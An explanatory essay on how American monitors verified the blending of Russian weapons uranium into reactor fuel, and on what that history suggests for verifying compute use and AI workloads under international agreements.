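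A count in the plants normally lasted 60 seconds. Livermore's 2013 account and the 2008 paper both print a spectrum, a graph of the counts at each energy, from a 300-second count of an American sample of 93 percent enriched oxide, not a Russian part. By mid-1999, after more than two years of use, every result had matched the enrichment Russia declared.

These figures come from the laboratory that built the instruments. Measuring parts inside closed containers is also the step most open to doubt. In *Russian and US technology development*, a survey of monitoring methods as of 2001, Bukharin says nobody had found a usable way to confirm HEU in warhead parts by passively detecting its radiation. The 186-keV gamma rays are weak, the parts are large and uneven, and working out the enrichment requires calibration against known samples, which he considers impractical in most inspections.

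The uranium programme avoided some of these difficulties. The monitors dealt with only a few known container types. The software already listed the walls of each type, and the monitors could calibrate in advance. They also did not have to rely on the reading from the closed container, because the same uranium reappeared as shavings later in the process. It seems fair to treat the container reading as a check that HEU was present, and the readings on shavings and oxide as the main evidence that it was weapons-grade.

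### Why the reading revealed little about the weapon

A full gamma-ray spectrum can reveal a good deal. American laboratory experts quoted by Bukharin explain that, if the detector's efficiency and position are known, the strength of the spectral lines sets a lower limit on the mass of the source. The lines can also indicate when the material was prepared, and the background between them helps to estimate the thickness of any material between the source and the detector. If the detector's efficiency is known, even the best distance for placing it gives a hint of the part's size.

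Soviet weapons scientists knew this. In 1989 American physicists measured gamma rays from a cruise missile launcher on a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. Steve Fetter, who took part, recalls in Columbia University's *Steve Fetter Oral History* that staff from the weapons laboratories disapproved even though the measurement was limited to five minutes, and that Mikhail Gorbachev overruled them.

The enrichment reading avoids most of this because it uses one energy band, a narrow view and a thick sample. Extra uranium behind the surface layer or outside the detector's view does not change the count. The count therefore reveals almost nothing about mass or shape, except that the part is at least a few millimetres thick and fills a small window.

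A low-resolution detector, a small opening, short counts and Russian operators together kept the measurements from revealing weapon parts. The sodium iodide crystal alone would not have guaranteed this. Bukharin describes an American system, in use at the Pantex warhead plant, that also has sodium iodide detectors. It records the whole low-resolution spectrum, mainly of plutonium parts, and the pattern is distinctive enough to identify the type of part. The instruments in Russia could have recorded a spectrum too, and the laptop displayed one during each count so that the operator could see whether the equipment was working.

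### The rules on secrecy

According to GAO, the 1994 protocol on transparency arrangements allowed the United States to monitor only the concentration of uranium-235 in the uranium that the plants were processing. Russia had already stated publicly that this concentration averaged at least 90 percent, so a reading between 85 and 95 percent confirmed what the Americans already knew and revealed little else.

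American monitors were not certified to work in Russian nuclear plants, so Russian technicians operated the instruments while the Americans watched, and both sides could write down the result. Decman and colleagues designed the software so that the operator needed little knowledge of computers or English. The arrangement also let the Russians, who had secrets to protect, control where the detector pointed and for how long.

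An operator might, in principle, have used that control to cheat. The laptop prompted for the type of container and corrected for its wall. If a technician entered a 3.6-millimetre steel wall for a bare sample, the correction would multiply the reading by 1.5 and make uranium enriched to 60 percent look like 90 percent. But to make reactor fuel look like weapons uranium, the technician would have had to enter a steel wall about 26 millimetres thick, and the monitors were looking at the same screen. The limit on what the Americans could touch therefore did little to weaken their monitoring.

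They could also read the plants' accounting records, and they took copies home to compare with their own notes. The records contained some sensitive commercial information but nothing that Russia classified for national security.

The blending stayed in Russia because the exact isotopic composition of the HEU was secret, and the monitors were not allowed to learn it either. A buyer who received undiluted HEU could measure the precise share of every isotope in a laboratory. Pavlov and Rybachenkov do not explain why Russia classified these figures, but the rarer isotopes carry traces of how a country made its uranium. GAO cites a US government estimate that most of the uranium used for Soviet HEU came from fuel that had already been in plutonium-production reactors. Time in a reactor produces uranium-232, which does not occur in nature in measurable amounts. Bukharin notes that American HEU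 contains 100 to 200 parts per trillion of it because it was also made with uranium that had been in reactors.

The rarer isotopes also explain the use of 1.5 percent blendstock, which kept the fuel within the industry standard. According to the WISE Uranium Project's *Uranium Downblending*, dilution with natural or depleted uranium would often leave too much of the HEU's uranium-234 and uranium-236 in the mixture. To turn one kilogram of 90 percent HEU into 4.4 percent fuel, an operator needs about 23 kilograms of natural uranium but nearly 30 kilograms of 1.5 percent blendstock, because the blendstock already contains more uranium-235. The larger amount leaves about a fifth less of the HEU's unwanted isotopes in each kilogram of fuel.

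### The proposal to hide the parts behind a shroud

Cutting was still the only step at these two plants where the monitors lost sight of the uranium. In October 1996, Russia had agreed to let Americans observe the cutting as part of a package tied to an advance payment. The Energy Department was still negotiating for that access in 1999, because anyone watching the machine would see the shape of the weapon part.

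The department suggested covering the parts with a shroud while the monitors were in the room. The monitors would see a covered object go to the machine and shavings come out. GAO reports that the Mayak plant at Ozersk had shown interest in a demonstration but that the Russian atomic ministry had not approved one. The proposal probably went no further. Livermore's description of the programme in 2013, its last year, still has the monitors checking the shavings after the cutting and does not mention a shroud.

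The idea was technically sound, and Russian experts had tried something similar in a joint research programme with American laboratories. According to Bukharin, they used a high-pressure water jet to cut up non-nuclear warhead parts behind a shroud. They placed a metal plate behind the hidden part so that the jet cut through both, then gave the remains of the plate to the inspectors as evidence of the cutting.

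Because of the gap, a plant could have set the weapon part aside during the cutting and produced shavings from other HEU. The Americans would then have been wrong about where the metal came from, and Russia would have kept a finished part. But the substitute would also have had to be about 90 percent enriched to pass the next reading, so Russia would still have given up the same amount of weapons-grade uranium.

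So the gap weakened the claim that the uranium came from warheads much more than the claim that bomb material was becoming fuel. The instruments could not show the origin, since HEU gives the same reading whether it comes from a warhead or a storeroom. GAO put its assessment of the warhead claim in a classified version of its report. The public version says American officials were highly confident that the uranium was weapons-grade when monitors were present, but could not track it through the whole process.

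### Settling the quantity before the instrument

The two sides decided what monitors could learn before they decided how to measure it. The 1994 protocol limited monitors to learning the concentration of uranium-235. American monitors began their visits in February 1996 without portable detectors, and the two sides did not agree on using them until that October. They finished the procedures in December, and Russian technicians first used the detectors at Seversk in January 1997. By then the dispute over equipment was narrow. An instrument had to measure the concentration well enough while revealing as little else as possible, and the germanium detector was worse at keeping other information hidden.

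In warhead inspection, an "attribute" is a property that an instrument can confirm with a yes or a no. Bukharin writes that a useful attribute must be relevant, measurable and acceptable to everyone involved. Enrichment was even easier to confirm, because Russia did not mind the Americans seeing an approximate number.

Plutonium was harder to confirm because Russian law made its isotopic composition secret, although the United States had declassified its own in 1964. For a planned store at Mayak for plutonium from warheads, American laboratories therefore developed a system that tested six attributes, including whether a container held more than 500 grams of plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether the plutonium dated from before 1997. The laboratories demonstrated the system to Russian experts at Los Alamos in August 2000 on a real, classified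 warhead component.

This system needed an information barrier, which is equipment or a procedure that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer. The inspectors saw coloured lights, while a computer with no permanent memory processed the secret data inside a shielded box. A watchdog circuit cut the power if anyone opened a hatch. A host could still fear a hidden transmitter, and an inspector could fear a hidden switch that turned the light green. The remedies in Bukharin's survey include software simple enough to check line by line, tests on unclassified samples, and storage that neither side can open alone. The uranium monitors, by contrast, could manage with a commercial detector and a laptop.

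This suggests that states negotiating a compute agreement should first find a quantity that changes when someone cheats and that they can safely show a rival, and then design the equipment to measure it. That inference goes beyond what the uranium negotiators wrote. Of the measures discussed so far, the amount of data passing between racks comes closest, because a meter can count bytes without reading them. But developers have ways to reduce that traffic, whereas a plant operator cannot change how many gamma rays a gram of uranium-235 emits.

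## Measuring the blending inside Russian plants

The portable detector suited metal and oxide, which stayed still while a technician measured them. At the blend point, however, the uranium was uranium hexafluoride gas flowing through pipes at less than a tenth of atmospheric pressure. Three pipes met there in a T. One carried in HEU gas at about 90 percent uranium-235, another carried in blendstock at 1.5 percent, and the mixture left through the third at a little over 4 percent. From a reading on the third pipe alone, the Americans could not have distinguished diluted weapons uranium from ordinary reactor fuel, so they wanted to measure all three.

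### The mixing balance

Mixing, like enrichment, conserves both the total uranium and the uranium-235. If H tons of HEU and B tons of blendstock make P tons of product, and x stands for the enrichment of each, then

H + B = P, and H × x_H + B × x_B = P × x_P

Eliminating B gives the amount of product per ton of HEU:

P / H = (x_H − x_B) / (x_P − x_B)

Blending 90 percent HEU with 1.5 percent blendstock to make 4.4 percent product yields 88.5 / 2.9, or about 30.5 tons of LEU for each ton of HEU. The full 500 tons should therefore have produced about 15,260 tons, close to the 15,200 that Pavlov and Rybachenkov report. The early deliveries are also consistent, since by the end of 1998 Russia had shipped 1,487 tons of LEU for 51 tons of HEU, which corresponds to an average product of about 4.5 percent.

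These totals are consistent with honest blending, but ordinary reactor fuel would have weighed the same, so the balance is evidence only if someone measures what goes into the pipes. *The Blend Down Monitoring System Demonstration at the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (March-Leuba, Powell and colleagues, 1999) lists typical flows of uranium-235 at a blend point: about 0.5 grams a second in the HEU pipe, 0.2 in the blendstock pipe and 0.7 in the product pipe. The first two add up to the third, as they should. At 0.5 grams of uranium-235 a second, the HEU pipe carries some 48 kilograms of HEU a day, enough for about two warheads at the customary 25 kilograms each.

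### Eleven samples in under three years

Before the Americans had instruments on the pipes, they relied on samples. From February 1996 to October 1998, their monitors at the Ural plant in Novouralsk could request samples from the blend point up to four times a year, at times they chose. Russian technicians drew and analysed the samples while the monitors watched. According to GAO, there were 11 samples in all, and the US Energy Department paid the plant $124,391 for the analyses. Keeping the samples in the plant's laboratory presumably protected the HEU's secret isotopic composition.

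All 11 analyses showed weapons-grade HEU going into the blend. If the plant had blended real HEU only a fraction p of the time, the chance that 11 random samples would all have found it is p^11, which falls to about 5 percent when p is 0.76. The samples therefore made it unlikely that less than about three quarters of the blending was genuine, but they left room for a large shortfall. This estimate assumes that the technicians could not switch the flow between the request and the sampling, an assumption that seems likely to hold with monitors standing there.

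The Americans had other evidence at the Ural plant, where they kept a permanent office and could visit the blending area every day. At Seversk and Zelenogorsk, during six visits a year, they could only measure the HEU containers before blending.

### Reading the enrichment of a moving gas

In late 1996 Russia agreed to let the United States install permanent instruments, called the Blend Down Monitoring System (BDMS). Los Alamos National Laboratory developed the part that measures enrichment, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed the part that measures flow. Each of the three pipes had both parts.

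The enrichment monitor counts the same 186-keV gamma rays as the portable detector, but the count alone gives the enrichment only if the sample is thick. Gas at low pressure absorbs very little of its own radiation, so doubling the pressure doubles the count. The instrument therefore also has to measure how much uranium is in the pipe.

It does this with a small radioactive source, usually cobalt-57, that sends 122-keV gamma rays through the pipe to a detector on the other side. The more uranium there is in the way, the fewer rays arrive. If I₀ is the count through the empty pipe and I the count with gas in it, the quantity of uranium is proportional to ln(I₀/I). Dividing one measurement by the other gives

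Enrichment = K × R / ln(I₀/I)

where R is the 186-keV count after subtracting the background and K is a constant found by calibration. Doubling the pressure doubles both R and the logarithm, so the enrichment reading stays the same.

The laboratories tested the monitor in 1998 at a working American enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky. They used gas at 1.5 percent enrichment, the hardest case because it gives off so few gamma rays. March-Leuba and colleagues report that most readings fell within one standard deviation of the plant's own figures. In late June the enrichment of the plant's gas drifted down from about 1.55 to 1.1 percent, and the monitor's readings fell with it. Varying the pressure threefold made no difference. The engineers also checked for uranium deposits inside the pipe, which would have made the readings too high, and found no significant ones.

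### Marking the gas to find its speed

Measuring enrichment does not show how much uranium is flowing through a pipe. Flow meters normally go inside the pipe, but the two governments wanted a system that clamped onto the existing pipes without cutting them. Mastal, Benton and Glaser (1999) explain in *Implementation of U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement* that this requirement is why the system needed radioactive sources and approval from several Russian regulators.

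The flow monitor creates a mark in the gas and times how long the mark takes to travel down the pipe:

1. Four tiny sources of californium-252, three micrograms each, sit around the pipe and emit neutrons. A block of polyethylene slows the neutrons down.
2. The slow neutrons split a small number of uranium-235 atoms in the passing gas.
3. The fragments of those atoms travel along with the gas and give off gamma rays for some time afterwards.
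4. A shutter lined with lithium, which absorbs neutrons, opens for ten seconds and closes for ten, so the gas carries alternating stretches with more and fewer fragments.
5. Detectors farther down the pipe count the gamma rays as each stretch arrives.

If the detectors are a distance L from the source and the pulse arrives after a delay τ, the gas is moving at L/τ. In one run at Paducah the distance was about 3 metres and the delay about 6 seconds, so the speed was 0.5 metres a second. The height of the pulse shows how much uranium-235 each metre of pipe contains, because more uranium-235 means more fissions. Multiplying the two gives the flow:

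Uranium-235 flow = (L/τ) × (grams of uranium-235 per metre)

In a typical HEU pipe the gas moves at about 0.1 metres a second and holds 5 grams of uranium-235 per metre, which gives the 0.5 grams a second mentioned above.

The pulse is faint, and the source itself makes the detector counts jump the moment the shutter opens. *Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation for Transparency in HEU Blenddown* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 1999) describes how the software estimates the speed despite this. It averages the counts over hours, compares the result with the profile expected at each possible speed, and picks the speed with the smallest error. It updates the estimate every minute.

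Low gas density also limits the method, because fragments fly a long way through a thin gas and stop if they reach the pipe wall. Uckan, Oberer and colleagues (2001) state in *Measurement Methodology of the Fissile Mass Flow Monitor* that fragments must, on average, travel less than the pipe's diameter. The engineers therefore recommended regulating the gas pressure and had to calculate what share of the fragments stayed in the flow.

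Because the flow measurement times a moving mark, uranium stuck to the pipe wall cannot produce a delayed pulse. A piece of HEU hidden against the pipe should not produce one either. It might raise the enrichment reading, but it would add nothing to the measured flow.

### Following the HEU into the product

A plant could cheat even if all three pipes were monitored. It could run HEU past the instruments, divert it back to storage just before the junction, and feed the product pipe with ordinary LEU from elsewhere. The readings on all three pipes would still be plausible.

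To close the loophole, the system adds a second, slower pattern to the HEU. The HEU shutter runs its ten-second cycle for ten minutes and then stays closed for the next ten. If the HEU flows into the product, the gamma count in the product pipe should rise and fall on the same 20-minute cycle, after a delay.

The detectors on the product pipe may be close enough to the HEU shutter to register its movement directly, so for this test the software uses only counts taken while all the shutters are closed. It sorts them into 20 one-minute slots and averages each slot over many cycles. One statistical test checks whether the 20 averages vary more than chance would produce, and another checks whether they fit a pattern of ten minutes up and ten minutes down. The software multiplies the two confidence levels and reports the result.

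That figure measures confidence that HEU is reaching the product pipe, not the share of the HEU that arrives. The monitors had to calculate that share from the flow readings and the mixing balance.

### How well it worked

American engineers installed the first BDMS at the Ural plant in January and February 1999. GAO reports that it measured enrichment accurately but needed adjustment before it could properly measure the amount of LEU. The adjustment may have been needed because of a fault that appeared in the flow monitors during calibration. The plant had a main blending line and a reserve line, each with its own system. According to *Commissioning Measurements and Experience*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge, each flow monitor worked when it ran alone, but both failed when they ran together. Electrical interference was sending false signals down the cable that synchronized their shutters.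 The engineers reproduced the fault at Oak Ridge and fixed it on a three-day visit in June.

Sources differ slightly on the system's required accuracy. GAO gives plus or minus 20 percent for the flow. *Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor and Its Implementation* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 2005), the engineers' report on Seversk, gives plus or minus 25 percent for the flow of uranium-235 and 5 percent for the speed of the gas.

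The actual results at Seversk were much closer. The BDMS differed from the plant's own measurements by 1.5 percent in the HEU pipe, 8.8 percent in the blendstock pipe and 0.2 percent in the product pipe. The plant was the party under inspection, so the close match would be weaker evidence if its operators had been able to adjust their figures to fit the BDMS readings. The Paducah test doesn't have that weakness, because both the instruments and the plant were American.

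Confidence in the tracing results at Seversk ranged from 65 to 99 percent. A result at 65 percent would be weak evidence on its own, but the system ran around the clock and the monitors did not depend on any single reading.

The equipment was also dependable. *Highly Enriched Uranium Transparency Program* (Benton, Leich and DiSabatino, 2006) set a target of 95 percent operability for 2006, after the equipment had reached 100 percent the year before. If the instruments at all three plants had been down for 5 percent of the year, or about 18 days, while blending continued at the usual rate, about 1.5 tons of HEU would have passed unmeasured. Human monitors covered less time, staffing the permanent office at the Ural plant for 80 percent of the plant's operating time in 2005.

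Coverage of the plants took longer. The Ural plant was due to blend only 12 of the 30 tons planned for 1999. Zelenogorsk received its BDMS in 2003 and Seversk in October 2004, and only then did the instruments watch all of the blending. (How the two sides argued over installation and data belongs to the history of the negotiations.)

The United States made 22 visits in fiscal 2005 and planned 28 for 2006, although Pavlov and Rybachenkov write that the BDMS removed the need for regular visits. The visits make sense because they covered everything before the blend point, and the BDMS covered only the blend point itself.

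### What a 20 percent error could hide

Twenty percent of 30 tons is 6 tons of HEU a year, enough for 240 warheads. Twenty-five percent would be 7.5 tons, enough for 300.

Longer measurement would not necessarily have reduced this uncertainty. The speed of the gas was measured to within 5 percent, so most of the uncertainty must have come from converting the height of the pulse into grams. The engineers calculated that conversion factor with a computer simulation of the pipe and detectors and confirmed it in tests. Random errors average out over time, but any error in the factor would have been in the same direction every day.

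Russia could not have exploited the whole 20 percent unnoticed, however, because it still had to deliver the fuel. Suppose it had declared 30 tons of HEU, blended only 24 and shipped the full 915 or so tons of LEU at 4.4 percent. The blendstock would have had to supply the missing 5.4 tons of uranium-235, which would have meant raising its enrichment from 1.5 to about 2.1 percent. The blendstock pipe had its own enrichment monitor, and at Paducah the same kind of instrument had tracked a smaller change at about that enrichment.

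Russia would also have gained little by deceiving the monitors this way. Under the earlier assumptions of natural uranium feed and 0.3 percent tails, the richer blendstock would have taken about 840,000 extra SWU, while enriching 6 new tons of HEU from natural uranium takes about 1.16 million. The deception would have saved little more than a quarter of the work of making the material openly, and the deal did not limit Russia's centrifuges.

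The balance also allows an estimate of the HEU that doesn't depend on the flow monitor at all:

H = P × (x_P − x_B) / (x_H − x_B)

P and x_P are the weight and enrichment of the LEU, which the buyer had good commercial reason to check. From 1999 USEC sent the Energy Department monthly records on the contents of the cylinders, each of which held about 1.5 tons. The other two figures came from the enrichment monitors. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the blendstock reading would throw the estimate off by about 1 ton in 30. This calculation is inferred from the published figures, and American analysts may have done it differently. In their 2005 account, Benton and colleagues describe comparing the monitoring data with Russia's declared processing rates and the plants' accounting documents.

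An error of a ton or even 6 tons also mattered less because Russia was openly keeping several hundred tons of HEU.

The wording of the American objectives suggests that confidence grew as the instruments spread. In 1999 Mastal and colleagues described the aim as confirming "that the HEU is blended into LEU". By 2005 the aim was to confirm that "the declared quantity" was blended into LEU.

The mixing balance tied rough measurements together, so a false figure for one pipe forced a detectable change in another. This would be useful in a compute agreement, but computing seems to have no equally strict law. A data centre's electricity use, chip-hours and the text it sends to customers are only loosely related, since better software or wasted power changes the ratios.

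### Why the equipment was simple

Dan Decman, who ran Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's part of the programme, told the laboratory's magazine that the monitoring systems "had to be simple, and they had to be reliable". They ran continuously inside Russian plants where American staff had little access, and they needed a modular design so that someone could replace a part quickly. The systems at the first two plants used commercial hardware available in 1997.

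The faults that did occur support this reasoning. At Paducah, a typing error in a start-up file stopped the enrichment monitor from saving its readings for about 12 days, even though this was an American plant to which the engineers had easy access. At Novouralsk, the interference fault took about four months to fix. Some maintenance was also unavoidable. Californium-252 has a half-life of about 2.65 years, so after two years the sources had lost roughly 40 percent of their strength and needed replacing.

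Russia had its own reasons to want equipment it could understand. The BDMS for Seversk arrived in 37 crates, and the Russian atomic agency spent 30 days on a security inspection. A Russian delegation had already practised the installation during a week of training at Oak Ridge, and a Russian commission later certified the working system. The sources contain no statement that the equipment was kept simple to make inspection easier, but a cabinet of ordinary commercial parts is easier to search for a hidden transmitter than a custom-built cabinet.

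At Seversk the signal from the LEU pipes was too weak. Using more californium would have strengthened it but exceeded the plant's radiation limit, so the plant instead fitted pipes 20 centimetres in diameter instead of 10, which let more gas pass the sources. The original plan had ruled out cutting any pipes, but by then Russian engineers were modifying their own plant to suit the American instruments.

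### What the pipes could not show

Like the portable detector, the BDMS could not establish where the HEU had come from, as State Department and Livermore officials told GAO. The HEU might not have come from weapons, because the Soviet Union had also used HEU to fuel naval, research and plutonium-production reactors.

The Americans could link the gas at the blend point to the weapon parts at Seversk and Ozersk only through seals, serial numbers and accounting documents. Any HEU added between checks would have looked the same in the pipe as HEU from weapons.

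## Checking AI workloads without revealing models

The American instruments could check secret uranium because its enrichment alone distinguished bomb material from fuel. No single measurement does this for AI workloads, and data centres hold more kinds of secrets. Model weights are the most valuable. Training code and data show how a company built the model. The same machines process customers' questions and documents, and some of those customers may be armed forces or intelligence agencies. An inspector with full access could check almost any rule, but no government would give a rival that access.

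### Why a power meter cannot replace the gamma-ray detector

Electricity use is the obvious candidate for a safe measurement. Every operation costs energy, and a meter on the supply cable never touches the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power that chips draw as

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ covers cooling and idle circuits. If r were fixed, as the gamma-ray output of a gram of uranium-235 is, the meter would give F directly. But r changes with the numbers being multiplied, the precision of the arithmetic and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these. From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a power reading alone could, at worst, miss hidden work exceeding the machine's whole declared capacity,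 and that tight extra restrictions cut this to about 6 percent.

Power readings also reveal little about what the work is for. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that detailed readings from inside a data centre do not yet identify workloads reliably, even when the operator does not try to disguise them.

Most proposals therefore rely on records. The inspected state declares what its chips did, and the inspecting state tests the declarations by having some of the work repeated.

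### Commit first, check later

The method depends on hashes, which are short strings that a program calculates from files. The same file always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A state can therefore give a rival the hash of a secret record without revealing the record. The state cannot swap in a different record later, because the hash would no longer match. Cryptographers call this a commitment.

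The most detailed account of the whole scheme is *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The two states agree on a group of servers and guard the space around it, so that data can enter or leave only through one monitored connection.
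2. A device on that connection, called a network tap, copies the traffic and calculates a hash for each batch.
3. The hashes go to the inspecting state. The inspected state receives an identical copy and checks that nothing else went out.
4. The inspected state keeps the traffic itself, together with a list showing which hashes belong to which jobs.
5. Later, the inspecting state picks hashes at random and sends its choice into a sealed computing facility.
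6. The inspected state feeds in the matching data, along with the model and settings it says it used. Computers in the facility confirm that the data fit the hashes, repeat the computation and apply the agreed rules.
7. If the computers agree with one another, the facility releases a pass or identifies the hashes that failed.

The inspecting state must receive the hashes before anyone knows which ones it will pick. Otherwise, the inspected state could prepare accurate records only for those.

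A check can go wrong in three ways. If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the inspected state has failed the check. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different result, either the declaration was false or something malfunctioned. If the computers in the facility produce different results from one another, the check is inconclusive and the two states have to investigate.

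### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction f of the records is false, and the inspecting state checks n of them at random. Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − f, so the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching the falsification. If 0.1 percent are false, the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. For a false fraction f, the number needed is about 3/f. The total number of records does not matter as long as it is much larger than the number of checks, so a site that answers a billion requests a day needs no more checks than one that answers a million. The same formula gave the earlier estimate that 11 samples at the Ural plant could expose only a shortfall of about a quarter or more.

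The result holds only if the inspected state cannot predict which jobs will be sampled. The records must also be complete, because nobody can sample a job that left no record.

Each check must also reliably detect false records. If 1 percent of records are false and a check detects a false record only half the time, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of catching the falsification, instead of 95 percent.

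Sampling also works only if false records make up a noticeable share of the total. If a cheat needed only ten false records out of a billion, the inspecting state would have to check about 300 million to be 95 percent sure of finding one. Sampling is therefore suited to detecting large-scale diversion of computing but nearly useless against a single forbidden request. Even for diversion, how large an undetected share is acceptable depends on the size of the site, since 1 percent of 100,000 chips is 1,000 chips.

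Records also differ in how much computing they cover. One might cover a short reply to a customer and another a week of training, so an agreement would presumably have to require sampling in proportion to the computing involved.

The checking itself would be cheap. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, costs out 3,200 checks, enough to catch a falsification of 0.1 percent with 96 percent probability. Each check repeats an exchange of 6,000 tokens with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, the total is

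2 × 100 billion × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 operations

A single H100 chip running at full speed would need about an hour for this. Longer exchanges take more computation, but Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, running continuously and imitating the AI chips in software, could do the job.

### When the same computation gives different answers

Recomputation assumes that repeating an honest computation gives the same result, but with AI systems it often doesn't. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers ran one input through the same large model 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers.

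Rounding causes most of this variation. A chip keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. If a chip keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the software and on how many customers' requests the chip is handling together. A tiny difference can change which word the model produces, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

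One remedy is to tolerate small differences. Karvonen and colleagues have the operator and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The checker then predicts each token in the operator's answer and scores how far the answer departs from those predictions. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the score almost perfectly distinguished honest operation from a compressed copy of the model that needs less computing power. A slightly higher randomness setting was harder to detect in one of the two models, because honest runs on two types of chip already differed.

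Cankaya's remedy is to reproduce the rounding exactly. Experiments on several Nvidia chips found that the results were identical when five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the model's weights
- the way the operator split the model across chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests processed together

Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the operator would need to log one extra whole number at each step. The only exception was software for running compressed models, which adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' arithmetic on an ordinary processor. For the most complicated part of a small model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values the chip produced.

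An operator could also make the service itself produce repeatable results. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text at normal speed, repeats the work in a fixed arrangement, and releases the text only if the two results match. Cankaya reports that an earlier method of keeping results from varying with the number of requests slowed the system by about 20 percent, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek says its newer software slows the system very little.

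Exact repetition settles whether a record is true, and it also prevents the operator from hiding information in the differences that a checker would otherwise have to tolerate. The earlier proposals for slowing AI training struggled with this channel.

All these results concern inference. Training adds steps in which chips combine results in a varying order, and each step depends on the ones before. A commenter on Cankaya's draft argues that making every training run exactly repeatable would mean re-engineering the whole software stack, from the mathematical libraries to the data pipeline. When Cankaya replied with evidence that inference is usually repeatable, the commenter accepted this but maintained that training is harder. Cankaya elsewhere suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready. The lack of methods for training is a serious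 gap, because the fullest draft agreement on superintelligence is built around a limit on training.

### Equipment that neither side trusts

A government has little reason to trust a rival's computer or a chip from the rival's suppliers. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that inspectors cannot check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

Commercial chips already have security features meant to reassure outsiders. One is the secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. The enclave can issue a signed statement of exactly which software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes safety audits inside such enclaves, in which each participant independently checks the statement and releases its data only if every detail matches. Britain's AI Security Institute has also piloted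 confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined.

That may be enough between companies that trust the chip's manufacturer, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that it is enough between rival states. They cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024 alone. Operators can't repair a flaw in the hardware with an update, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes that using these features to certify AI workloads for governments still needs research, and that for now they suit small jobs better than large training runs.

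*Verification for International AI Governance* suggests instead that narrow-purpose devices on the network generate the commitments, and that the states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre to do the checking. These devices need not be fast AI chips, so the states could make them together in older factories. The inspecting state could examine all the equipment but would keep some of its test questions secret, because a developer who knew the questions could prepare a model to pass.

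*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that needs no processor trusted by both sides. The inspecting state owns the device that calculates the hashes, so the inspected state has to be sure that the device sends out nothing but the hashes. A passive splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, gives the inspected state a copy of everything the device sends. The inspected state calculates the hashes itself and checks that they match. It also retransmits the device's hashes on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a message. Another splitter lets the inspecting state confirm that the hashes went through unchanged.

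The device also needs random numbers to overwrite parts of the traffic where someone could hide information. Neither state can be allowed to choose these numbers alone, so each commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one state chose at random.

Nobody has yet built this device. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, less than a thousandth of a typical data centre link's capacity, but other researchers have built comparable filters that run at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect the equipment to cost less than the engineers' time.

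The checking facility is harder to secure because it has to run large models. Cankaya's draft gives it at least three separate computers with different hardware and software, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. The facility releases a result only if all of them agree. Ordinary AI chips can do the heavy arithmetic. A small trusted computer gives them the inputs but withholds the answer that the inspected state declared, so a rigged chip could not simply copy it. A malicious computer could still leak a little information by deliberately disagreeing, because the absence of a result also conveys information. The states would have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

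The draft would put these computers inside the inspected state's own data centre, so that secret data never leave the building. A neutral centre would need less equipment and fewer guards, but the state would have to send its data there, and it might object even if the data were encrypted. The uranium deal took a similar approach to the draft's by keeping the Ural plant's samples in the plant's own laboratory.

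Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the facility. These are mathematical proofs that a computation gave a stated result, which anyone can check without seeing the secret inputs. The draft cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, so one chip could make about 108 proofs a day. The inspecting state would need proofs for only a sample of requests. A hundred such chips could make almost 11,000 proofs a day, and if all of them succeeded, the state could be 95 percent sure that less than 0.03 percent of the requests broke the rules. A model a hundred times larger might need ten times as many chips. Nobody seems to have built a proof system that also reproduces the chips' exact rounding.

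### False alarms

A failed check does not show whether the inspected state cheated, because a memory error or a mistake in a log would look the same. Suppose that 1 honest record in 10,000 fails for innocent reasons (an invented rate) and the inspecting state checks 3,000 records a day. It would get about 110 false alarms a year. The agreement would soon collapse if each alarm were treated as a violation, but excusing them all would remove any deterrent to cheating.

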